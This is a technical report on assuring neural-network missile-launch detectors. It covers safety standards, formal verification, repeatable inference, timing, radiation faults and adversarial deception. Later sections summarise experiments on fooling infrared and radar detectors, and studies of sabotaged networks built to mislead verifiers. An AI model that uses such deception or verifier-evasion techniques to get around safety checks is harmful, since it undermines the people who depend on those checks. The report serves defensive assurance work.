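A Class III model has no accepted route to use at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing risk-reduction principles are enough for any class. Only level D allows a model to keep learning in service. A launch detector could arguably be Class II for rejecting ordinary glare, where archives make thorough testing possible, and Class III for recognising a mass attack. The scheme has no numerical test for the boundary between Class II and Class III, so an assessor would have to judge which applies.

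Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises the report's description of an AI system as a model that an algorithm consults to produce an output such as a prediction. That description doesn't fit the neural networks that NASA used to help fly a modified F-15, which sent commands to the controls and received the results as feedback. It fits a launch detector well, since a detector takes in data and produces a score. His other criticism, that IEC 61508's techniques can't handle a "black box" whose inner workings engineers cannot analyse, applies fully to a launch detector. Using statistics instead remains controversial for safety software.

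ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the first two parts as projects in May 2024, and voting on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026. Lundteigen said in July that the work was still in progress. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope also includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

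The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the final text of part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The main changes IEC (2026) lists for part 3 do not mention AI, but they include new requirements for regression testing, which would be relevant to retraining, and for developers' offline tools, which might cover training software. There is also separate guidance on "data driven systems", but the 2025 draft's annex on application data concerns conventional software that users configure, not networks that learn from examples.

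### Putting less trust in the detector

Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid having to certify the network to a high level. They argue that assuring a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore propose surrounding the network with simpler, conventionally built "guards" that limit the harm it can do. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the goal as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

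Guards work best when they don't rely on AI for perception. A simple program can stop a robot arm from leaving a marked area, but a guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other cars, which usually come from another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that no one can assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built by learned perception. A launch detector has a similar problem because its whole job is perception.

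Dual phenomenology gives missile warning a good safeguard against false alarms, provided that the radar processing stays separate from the network. But if the network rejects a real launch before radar can see the missile, there is no infrared report for radar to confirm. Designers could guard against that by keeping the existing detection software running and letting the network add or rank reports but never remove them. A network fault could then delay a warning if an operator trusted a low ranking, but it could not delete the warning. However, operators would still receive all the false tracks that Northrop Grumman designed its filter to remove.

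## Mathematical proof of neural network behaviour

A test on 299 launches shows how a detector handles those 299 inputs, and any claim about other launches is an estimate. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property the output should have, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property holds everywhere in the region. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. The verifier may also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

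### Two proofs on a small network

The network that missed very bright launches earlier is small enough to verify by hand. It takes a brightness b and a movement score m, and reports a launch if the score s is at least 1:

- h₁ = max(0, b + m − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, b − 3)
- s = h₁ − 2h₂

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x). When x is positive, the unit is active and outputs x. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

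Suppose the network must never report a dim source, defined as one with b from 0 to 0.9 and m from 0 to 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Here b + m − 1 lies between −1 and 0.9, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.9. Since b − 3 is always negative, h₂ is 0. The score therefore can't exceed 0.9, which proves the property.

Now suppose the network must report every source with b from 2 to 4 and m from 1 to 2. The bounds put h₁ between 2 and 5 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the score could apparently be as low as 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. But the lowest h₁ needs b = 2 and the highest h₂ needs b = 4, which can't both be true. A verifier can avoid this error by treating the two states of the second ReLU separately:

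| Case | Score | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| b up to 3, h₂ inactive | b + m − 1 | 2, at b = 2 and m = 1 |
| b from 3, h₂ active | m − b + 5 | 2, at b = 4 and m = 1 |

The score is at least 2 in both cases, so the network reports every source in the region. If the engineer extends the region to b = 6, the second formula gives a score of 0 at b = 6 and m = 1. This counterexample is the bright missile the three tests missed despite full code coverage.

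The first ReLU needed no split because it is active throughout this region. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Practical verifiers therefore use bounds to settle as many ReLUs as possible and split only on the rest.

### The collision avoidance networks

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing avionics. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a way to shrink the table without a neural network.

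Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, adapted the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Their algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, and splits into two cases only after correcting the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the others. They checked ten properties, including these:

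| Situation | Required advice | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks in each version | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
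| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated | 11 hours |

Over all ten properties, they proved 130 of 171 cases, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5. All but one of the violations concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the requirement rather than the networks. The remaining violation was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

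These properties don't prove that aircraft will never collide. They also don't show that the networks match the table everywhere, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that researchers have not applied formal verification to that larger problem.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. In 2017, proving the property in the first row of the table took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the fastest tools needed only one to three seconds for many of them. The best tool on each of these sets achieved the following:

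| Networks | Property | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The ten properties from 2017 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | Still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably stable | Same label after small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
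| Traffic sign classifiers | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size matters less to verification than one might expect. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, while the traffic sign classifiers have fewer than 2 million. The size of the input region also matters, and some of the VGG16 properties allowed only one pixel to change.

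The object detector's task is the closest to launch detection, but the property to be proved is modest. If the network has found an object in one picture, it must still find that object when the pixels change slightly. The proof doesn't apply to a different picture of the same object.

Training a classifier to be more stable can also make it less accurate. One classifier labelled 83.5 percent of 10,000 test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66.0 percent of the images that the label would stay correct under brightness changes of up to 0.8 percent of full scale. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 57.2 percent. A warning authority that demanded proof that a detector could tolerate very noisy sensors might therefore get one that misses more launches when conditions are clear.

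The authority could ask developers for a similar figure, namely the share of unseen test launches that the detector reports and provably keeps reporting under a stated amount of noise. This would be more informative than a plain detection rate, but it would still be an estimate from a sample and would need as many launches as any other test.

### When the program differs from the mathematics

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order of the calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these rounding differences can invalidate a proof. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove that its label was stable. Then they searched the region covered by the proof for an image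 that the running program labelled differently. They tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the network, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases.

These failures occurred at the limit of what the verifier could prove. In the small network above, the lowest score was 2 and the threshold was 1, so ordinary rounding could not change the answer. Engineers could require a similar margin for a launch detector, but they would have to show that it exceeds the largest possible rounding error in the deployed program. Jia and Rinard warn that choosing a margin because it looks generous guarantees nothing, since a malicious designer can build the network to magnify the error.

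In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sabotaged networks whose behaviour changed with the order or precision of the arithmetic. These networks misled every verifier tested. An assessor could therefore prove that a missile detector's weights are safe, yet the detector could behave differently on the warning centre's computers.

One remedy is to restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers, so that the verifier and the running program compute exactly the same result. Researchers are also developing proofs that account for rounding, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

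### Which properties a launch detector could have

Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write down what an ACAS Xu network should do when another aircraft is directly ahead. Nobody can write a similar formula for which infrared images show a missile. Goodloe thinks this shortage of precise specifications is one reason why so many researchers verify the same few properties. Still, a warning authority could state several useful ones:

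| Property | Possible wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under sensor noise | If no pixel in a recorded launch changes by more than 1 percent, the detector still reports it | Launches unlike the recordings |
| No alarm below a signal strength | If no pixel exceeds the background by more than a set amount, the detector reports nothing | Bright false sources, such as sunlight on cloud |
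| Brightness never counts against a launch | Making a moving source brighter never lowers its score | Errors that don't depend on brightness |
| Agreement with a physics-based filter | If a handwritten filter finds a bright source accelerating like a missile, the detector reports it | Launches that the filter misses |

Checking the brightness property would have exposed the fault in the small network, whose score falls from 3 to 0 as b rises from 3 to 6 with m at 1. Current tools can check such properties. In the 2026 competition, several tools settled all 62 queries about networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some of those queries concerned whether the estimate moves in the right direction as an input changes.

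The competition also tested a property much like the filter property. A network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its output must stay within a set margin of a simple linear formula. Nine tools proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a violation in the other. But designers of missile warning systems would not need such a proof if they kept the handwritten filter running beside the network and never let the network remove the filter's reports.

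The taxiing example suggests a more ambitious approach to perception. Its developers put an image generator in front of the controller, so the verifier's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers describing the surroundings, instead of thousands of pixels. With a similar generator for missile plumes, an engineer could require the detector to report every missile of a certain type within a range of positions and cloud thicknesses. That requirement is much closer to what a warning authority wants to know. But the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so it would not apply if real plumes look different through thick cloud or an enemy deliberately changes how they look.

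### What credit DO-333 could give

DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C and, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, to DO-278A, the counterpart for ground software. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) explains that DO-178C lets developers replace certain tests with formal verification. Airbus, for instance, uses formal analysis to find a program's maximum running time and stack memory use. Developers could seek to replace tests in the same way for the code that runs a neural network, because this code is conventional software.

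Credit for the network's behaviour would be harder to get. The method must be sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true", in the standard's words as quoted in AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that for safety-critical software, soundness should cover floating-point calculations. The verifiers misled by Jia and Rinard and by Szász and colleagues would not meet that condition for the program in use.

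The verifiers may also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none. An assessor would need evidence that the chosen tool is reliable. NASA's *DO 330 case studies* examine how developers could provide that evidence under DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying tools. It would also help if verifiers produced proofs that a separate program could check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

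With a sound and qualified tool, a developer could reasonably claim credit for each property that the authority has adopted as a requirement. A proof that dim scenes never cause an alarm could replace all the tests of that requirement, provided it covers the program as installed, but not the tests of whether the detector finds real launches. It also would not rule out unintended behaviour elsewhere, which *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) highlights as a concern of the supplement. The four properties in the table do not cover most bright scenes, and the weights would remain untraceable.

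EASA's learning assurance may suit these proofs better, because EASA already asks for evidence that a network tolerates small disturbances. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied this use of formal methods in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, and Cofer (2023) presented formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several important objectives.

Proofs would be especially useful after retraining. The new weights invalidate the old proofs, but engineers can rerun a verifier in hours or days, whereas repeating a statistical test for rare false alarms could take centuries.

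## Making neural network inference repeatable

A proof or test result applies to a detector in service only if the installed program gives the same answers as the one that engineers assessed. Rounding can break a proof, and it can also make one trained network produce different scores on two computers. Engineers call a system without such variation deterministic, but they use the word for four different properties:

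| Property | Meaning for a launch detector | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The parameters don't change in use | Compare a checksum of the weights file |
| Bit-identical outputs | One recording always gets exactly the same score | Replay recordings and compare every digit |
| Bounded execution time | Every score arrives by a stated deadline | Analyse the code and processor for the longest possible run |
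| Predictable behaviour on new inputs | The detector is right about launches it has never seen | Test it on unseen launches, which gives only an estimate |

With suitable hardware, developers can use existing standards to secure the first three properties for a neural network. The fourth depends on what the network learned, so better control of the computer doesn't help secure it.

### Why one network gives different scores

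Computers usually store a network's numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, the closest numbers that this format can hold are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A network computes its score from many long sums. Parallel hardware splits each sum among several units and combines the parts, so the order of addition depends on the hardware and software.

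Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran image classifiers on 75 computer configurations for *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023). The same trained network and image produced up to 26 different outputs. The 64 configurations that used ordinary processors (CPUs) each repeated their own results exactly, but those results often differed between configurations. On the 11 with graphics processors (GPUs), 39 of 99 outputs varied even on the same machine, because the software timed several calculation methods at start-up and chose the fastest, and the fastest method could change from one session to the next. One GPU produced four different outputs in 33 runs.

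These differences rarely change a classifier's answer, but they can. Schlögl and colleagues constructed an image to lie on the boundary between two labels. Two Intel processors labelled it "shirt" with a score of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor gave 0.49999996 and labelled it "coat". If the labels were "launch" and "no launch", the choice of processor would determine whether anyone received a warning.

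A rough calculation shows how often this might happen with ordinary inputs. If the scores of the 240,000 false tracks a year mentioned earlier were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a difference of one ten-millionth between two computers would change about one decision every 42 years. A difference of 0.001, which is possible with less precise number formats, would change 240 decisions a year. Real scores should cluster near 0 and 1, which would make both rates lower. In single precision, rounding therefore adds very little to a detector's error rate. It is a bigger problem for assessors, who can't easily tell a harmless rounding difference from a fault or an unauthorised change.

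### When other inputs affect the score

More surprisingly, a neural network's output can also depend on how many inputs the computer processes together, known as the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the varying output of text-generating large language models to this effect. The software changes how it splits up its sums when the batch size changes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. People often blame parallel units that finish in an unpredictable order, but the company ruled this out because the calculations it examined give identical results when repeated on an identical batch of requests.

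The company sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

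The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so the remaining 62 percent increase in running time could probably be reduced.

A launch detector that scores tracks in batches could have the same fault. A track's score would then depend slightly on how many other tracks were waiting, and a mass attack would produce batch sizes that testers may never have tried. Designers could avoid this by scoring one track at a time, or by padding every batch to the same size with blank tracks. They would have to show that the computer could still keep up with hundreds of missiles.

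### Integer arithmetic

Adding integers requires no rounding, so the result is the same in any order, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the computer can store. Engineers can convert a network's weights and intermediate values to integers, usually of 8 bits, and keep the running totals in a larger format.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested repeatability on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. When they ran a single-precision network on one board and changed only the software component that does the arithmetic, the outputs changed for all 1,000 test images, though the labels stayed the same. An 8-bit version of the network gave identical outputs with both software components and on all four boards. Two larger 8-bit networks, each tested on 500 images, also gave identical outputs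 on two boards whose processors use different instructions.

The result doesn't extend to every processor. Some Intel-type chips add pairs of products in a 16-bit space and replace any total above 32,767 with 32,767. On such a chip, 30,000 + 5,000 − 5,000 gives 27,767, while subtracting first gives 30,000. An assessor would therefore need to know both that the program uses integers and which instructions it uses.

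Engineers must also check how much accuracy they lose by converting a network to integers. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes this check for an Airbus network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. Because the trained network performed slightly better than required, the researchers could allow the installed version's output to differ from the original's by up to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 4,288 test samples, the 16-bit version differed by at most 0.0004 and passed, but the 12-bit version differed by up to 0.02 and failed.

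An allowance like this is easier to meet than bit-identical output and suits a weight estimate well. It suits a detector with a threshold less well, because a track whose score is within 0.008 of the threshold could get either answer. Engineers could find and check each such track in their archive, but they couldn't do that for future tracks.

### From a trained network to inspectable code

Researchers train networks with large software packages that are unsuitable for certified equipment, so someone has to describe the network in a form that programmers can implement exactly. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail for this description. The first gives only the mathematics, the second adds the number format, the third adds the order of every operation, and the fourth adds how the processor carries out each one. Only the fourth level ensures bit-identical results.

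The most common exchange format, ONNX, doesn't go far beyond the first level. It records the number format, for example, but not what should happen when an 8-bit calculation adds 1 to 127, the largest value it can hold. A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter version for safety-critical use. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research bodies ONERA and CEA, according to Critical Software, another member. An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies formal verification to some of the basic operations.

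Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* that few machine learning engineers use the SONNX format, and that its rigid definitions make programs much slower by ruling out hardware-specific optimisations. They instead used ordinary ONNX to transfer the network, then rebuilt its calculations in a design tool whose C code generator meets aviation's tool standard.

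They built nine versions for two avionics processors, using different compilers, settings and number formats. Eight versions matched the trained network bit for bit on all 2,110 test samples. The ninth differed because its compiler had used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. Turning that instruction off produced one of the eight matching versions. Real avionics hardware can therefore produce bit-identical output, at least for a small network, but a single compiler setting can change the output.

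The researchers also stored the weights as a DO-178C parameter data item, the category that Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected. They limited the total size of the weights and designed the code to work for any weights within that limit. Engineers can then retrain the network without changing the code or its certification records. This works well for the code, but it doesn't answer Dmitriev and colleagues' objection, because nobody has verified all the behaviour that new weights could cause.

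### Worst-case execution time

If a score arrives too late, the system misses the detection even if the score is correct. Engineers therefore need to know the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest that a program could take on a given processor. An analysis tool calculates it by finding the longest path through the code and adding up the most time that each step could take. Measurements alone can't establish the WCET, because the measured runs may not include the slowest one.

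Neural networks are easier to analyse in this way than most software. A simple network performs the same multiplications whether its input shows a missile or an empty sky, and its loops have a fixed length. Hardware causes most of the difficulty. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten runs of a network on an NVIDIA GPU, using code with no conditional branches. The first layer took almost the same time in every run, but the whole network took 16 to 54 milliseconds, averaging 24. The paper describes NVIDIA's GPUs as "black-boxes" for which no one can guarantee a WCET.

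ACETONE, a tool from ONERA and Airbus researchers, turns a trained network into plain C code that runs a fixed sequence of steps on a conventional processor instead of a GPU. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tool to processors with several cores. It uses static scheduling, which assigns each layer of the network to a core before the program runs.

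They tried this on an image network based on GoogLeNet, a well-known design:

| Part of the network | Bound on one core | Bound on four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8 percent |
| Section with parallel branches | 4.81 billion cycles | 2.60 billion cycles | 46 percent |

The overall gain was small because two early layers account for 83 percent of the total, and the schedule didn't divide them. At a billion cycles per second, 29 billion cycles take 29 seconds, but the Defense Innovation Unit wants its proposed engine to produce alerts within five seconds. A warning centre would need a smaller network, a faster processor or a finer division of the work. The researchers calculated the bounds for a different chip from the one they used for their measurements, because their analysis tool didn't support the chip they measured.

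Floating-point arithmetic can also make timing harder to analyze. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), researchers could not guarantee a 100-millisecond deadline for a model racing car without a library that avoids floating-point arithmetic. Integer arithmetic can therefore help with timing as well as repeatability.

### Multicore processors, FPGAs and graphics chips

Cores that share memory can delay one another. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues added a margin to their bounds to allow for this, but did not study the interference exactly. In their measurements, one layer was far slower in one run out of ten, so a short test could easily miss a rare delay.

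EASA published aviation guidance on interference between processor cores in 2022 as AMC 20-193, and the FAA followed with a similar circular. Developers who use the guidance identify every way one core could slow another, such as through a shared cache or memory bus, and then show that the software still meets its deadlines. For a launch detector, they would need to run the neural network while the other cores use memory as heavily as possible.

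A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) offers tighter control over timing. Engineers configure this chip's circuits after manufacture, so they can build the network's arithmetic directly into it. If one score takes 2 million clock cycles at 100 million cycles per second, it always takes 20 milliseconds, provided the circuit never waits for external memory. The relevant standard is DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, with the same levels from A to E. Developers trace requirements to the circuit design and its tests. They can do this for circuits that multiply and add, but the weights are as hard to trace as in software.

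GPUs are much faster for large networks, and safety-critical equipment can use them through restricted programming interfaces. The best known are OpenGL SC and Vulkan SC, from the industry consortium Khronos. With Vulkan SC, developers prepare GPU programs in advance and reserve memory at start-up, which removes two causes of unpredictable delay. But developers still can't see from the interface how the chip schedules its work. NVIDIA hasn't officially documented how its matrix units round numbers, and their results differ between chip generations, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A warning centre that replaced its GPUs with a newer model could therefore get slightly different scores from the same weights.

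### Bit flips in orbit

Most of the processing described in Strategic Command's instruction takes place on the ground. If a future detector ran on the satellite, radiation would be another source of variation, because a charged particle can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. Suppose a weight is 0.5 in single precision. Flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would overwhelm every other number in the network. Another advantage of 8-bit integers is that no single flip can change the stored value by more than 128 steps.

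*Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) describes an experiment that injected errors into a chip running neural networks, with 20,000 runs per network. With 16 errors in a run, about 70 percent of the results from YOLO, an object detector, were numerically wrong, but its accuracy score fell by only 8.95 percent. More than 1 percent of runs stopped altogether. The experiment shows that many errors do little harm, but it can't show how often errors would occur in orbit.

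Engineers can protect memory with error-correcting codes and recheck the weights' checksum regularly. Valot and colleagues check the checksum when the computer starts, which would not catch a bit flip that happens later. On an FPGA, a flip in the configuration memory can alter the circuit. Repeatability makes such faults easier to find, because if two chips should produce identical outputs from the same data, any difference means that something has failed.

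### Replaying an incident, and repeating a mistake

Suppose a detector reports a launch that never happened. If the centre saved the sensor data and the detector is repeatable, investigators can run it again, get the same score and then change one thing at a time. They might remove a patch of sunlit cloud and find that the score drops from 0.93 to 0.08. If the replay gives a different score, they should look for a hardware fault or a wrong software version. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an article about running networks on Android devices, describes a similar need to replay a self-driving car's decisions. It warns that tracking every version of the drivers (the software that controls the hardware) takes considerable work.

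Repeatability also strengthens the check that the fielded software matches the certified copy. Engineers can compare the files to confirm that the centre installed the right program, then compare scores on a set of recordings to confirm that it runs correctly on the centre's own computer. After a move to a new processor, they can replay 10,000 archived tracks, and identical scores mean that the earlier results for those tracks still hold. Retraining should change the scores, but with repeatable inference engineers know that any changed decision comes from the new weights and not from rounding.

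The same methods can help a team check for sabotage by repeating the training. This is demanding because changing a single bit in the starting weights can lead to a very different network (*Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026). However, *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides software for auditing any step of its model's main training run, and the audit can be done on several kinds of processor, including ordinary CPUs.

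Repeatability does not make the answers right. The helicopter network's estimates were wrong by an average of 1.9 percent of maximum take-off weight, and all eight matching versions made the same errors. The small network described earlier would run perfectly in integers, on time and with fixed weights, and still miss the same very bright missile every time. Neither replaying the recording 1,000 times nor running a bit-identical copy at a backup site would add evidence about other launches, and an operator who sees launch reports from both sites would still have only one judgement about the launch.

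## Random faults compared with deliberate deception

Two different sensors protect against mistakes much better than two copies of one network, and safety engineers have a standard way to calculate how much a second sensor helps. The calculation works for hardware that fails at random, but not for an adversary's attempts to mislead the sensors, which a missile warning system has to expect.

### What a second sensor is worth

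Engineers usually assume that hardware fails at a constant rate, so a receiver that has run for five years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. They use that rate and the time between inspections to calculate the probability q that a sensor is out of order when a launch happens. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000 for both an infrared satellite and a radar, and either can raise a warning by itself. If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make the other more likely, the probability that both sensors miss the launch is q × q, or 1 in a million.

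But one cause can sometimes disable both. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, lists things that make this more likely, such as sharing a design, software, maintenance staff or location. Engineers allow for such causes with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of each sensor's failures that come from a shared cause:

P(both miss) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

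| β | Probability that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5 percent | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 9,900 |

If only 5 percent of failures are shared, the pair is about 50 times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent. Adding a third sensor with the same β would leave the chance of all the sensors failing at about 1 in 20,000, because in this model a shared cause disables every sensor at once. Rausand counts this as a limitation, since a real cause might disable only two of the three.

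Engineers rarely have enough data to measure β, so IEC 61508 offers a checklist of about 40 questions to estimate it. For sensors, the resulting value is between 1 and 10 percent. An infrared satellite and a radar should score well on the questions about physical separation and different technology. According to Rausand, the checklist also covers matters such as staff training, maintenance and temperature control, but none of its eight topics is deception.

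### Why an adversary has no failure rate

Now suppose that an adversary may try to hide an attack from both sensors. The probability that both miss it is then roughly:

P(adversary tries) × P(deception works, given that they try) + 1 in 20,000

If each of the first two probabilities were 10 percent, the combined probability would be about 1 percent, 200 times the figure for random failures. The 10 percent figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real probabilities by counting past failures, because they depend on what the adversary wants and can do. Both may change after a political crisis or a successful experiment. An adversary who finds a deception that works can also use it every time.

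An adversary can also choose when to attack. A sensor that is out of order 1/1,000 of the time is out for about nine hours a year. If an attacker knows when those hours fall and strikes then, the probability that the sensor is out during the attack is 1 rather than 1/1,000.

Testing has the same problem. Suppose a red team (a group that plays the adversary) tries 299 times to deceive a detector and fails each time. The earlier formula for 299 launches would show that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed only if future attempts resembled the tested ones, and an adversary has good reason to try something else.

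### The scene, the training data and the software

An adversary could mislead a learned detector in three places:

| What the adversary changes | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | A decoy, concealment or a false heat signature | A different type of sensor |
| The training data | Real launches with false labels | An audit of the recordings and labels |
| The software | An intruder replaces the weights file | A checksum or a replay of known recordings |

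When an adversary stages a false scene, every sensor and computer may still be working correctly. The satellite accurately measures the heat in front of it and the software runs as certified, so checksums, access controls and repeatable arithmetic can't expose the deception.

The scene and the training data are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Developers learn what a foreign missile looks like mainly by watching its tests, so the adversary produces some of the training data. If its missiles behave differently in war, that data will be misleading even though nobody has tampered with it.

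### Experiments on infrared detectors

The most direct public experiments tested infrared cameras used to detect people. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) photographed pedestrians wearing cold patches outdoors, from 4.8 to 8.4 metres away. Across 232 images, the detector missed about 93 percent of the people it would otherwise have found. It missed all of them at up to 6 metres and 85 percent at 8.4 metres, where each person filled fewer pixels.

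They also altered stored images to test nine detectors on five image collections. The deception worked 53 to 78 percent of the time on average, depending on the collection. Success rates varied much more between detectors. On one collection, the deception worked 90 percent of the time against one detector and 20 percent against another. A pattern designed against one detector also worked on some others, with success rates from 14 to 63 percent. Keeping a missile detector's weights secret would therefore help, but an adversary might still succeed by practising on a substitute.

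At China's National University of Defense Technology, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, compared three disguises in different surroundings. Their detector found 98.7 percent of undisguised people in baseline tests. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each disguise worked:

| Disguise | Indoors | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 82 | 53 |
| Designed for open country | 93 | 91 | 31 |
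| Designed for a city | 94 | 69 | 80 |

A disguise that nearly always worked in open country failed more than two-thirds of the time in a city. A deceiver therefore needs to know both the detector and the background, which makes deception harder in practice than on stored images.

Ranking these experiments by their success rates would be a mistake. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) calls the evaluation methods in earlier work inconsistent and proposes a common set of measures. A certifier would need to agree on such measures before comparing two suppliers' detectors.

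### Experiments on radar and combined sensors

Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, found that classical processing was easier to deceive than neural networks in short-range radar imaging, which airports use to screen passengers. They recorded signals in a laboratory with targets about 23 centimetres away, then used the recordings to simulate deception of five classical and five learned imaging methods.

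In one test, the simulated deceiver tried to replace the target with a blank image, using a tenth of the radar's power. Averaging the published results for each group gives these similarity scores, where 1 means identical:

| Imaging method | Similarity to the true image | Similarity to the blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Learned | 0.59 | 0.17 |

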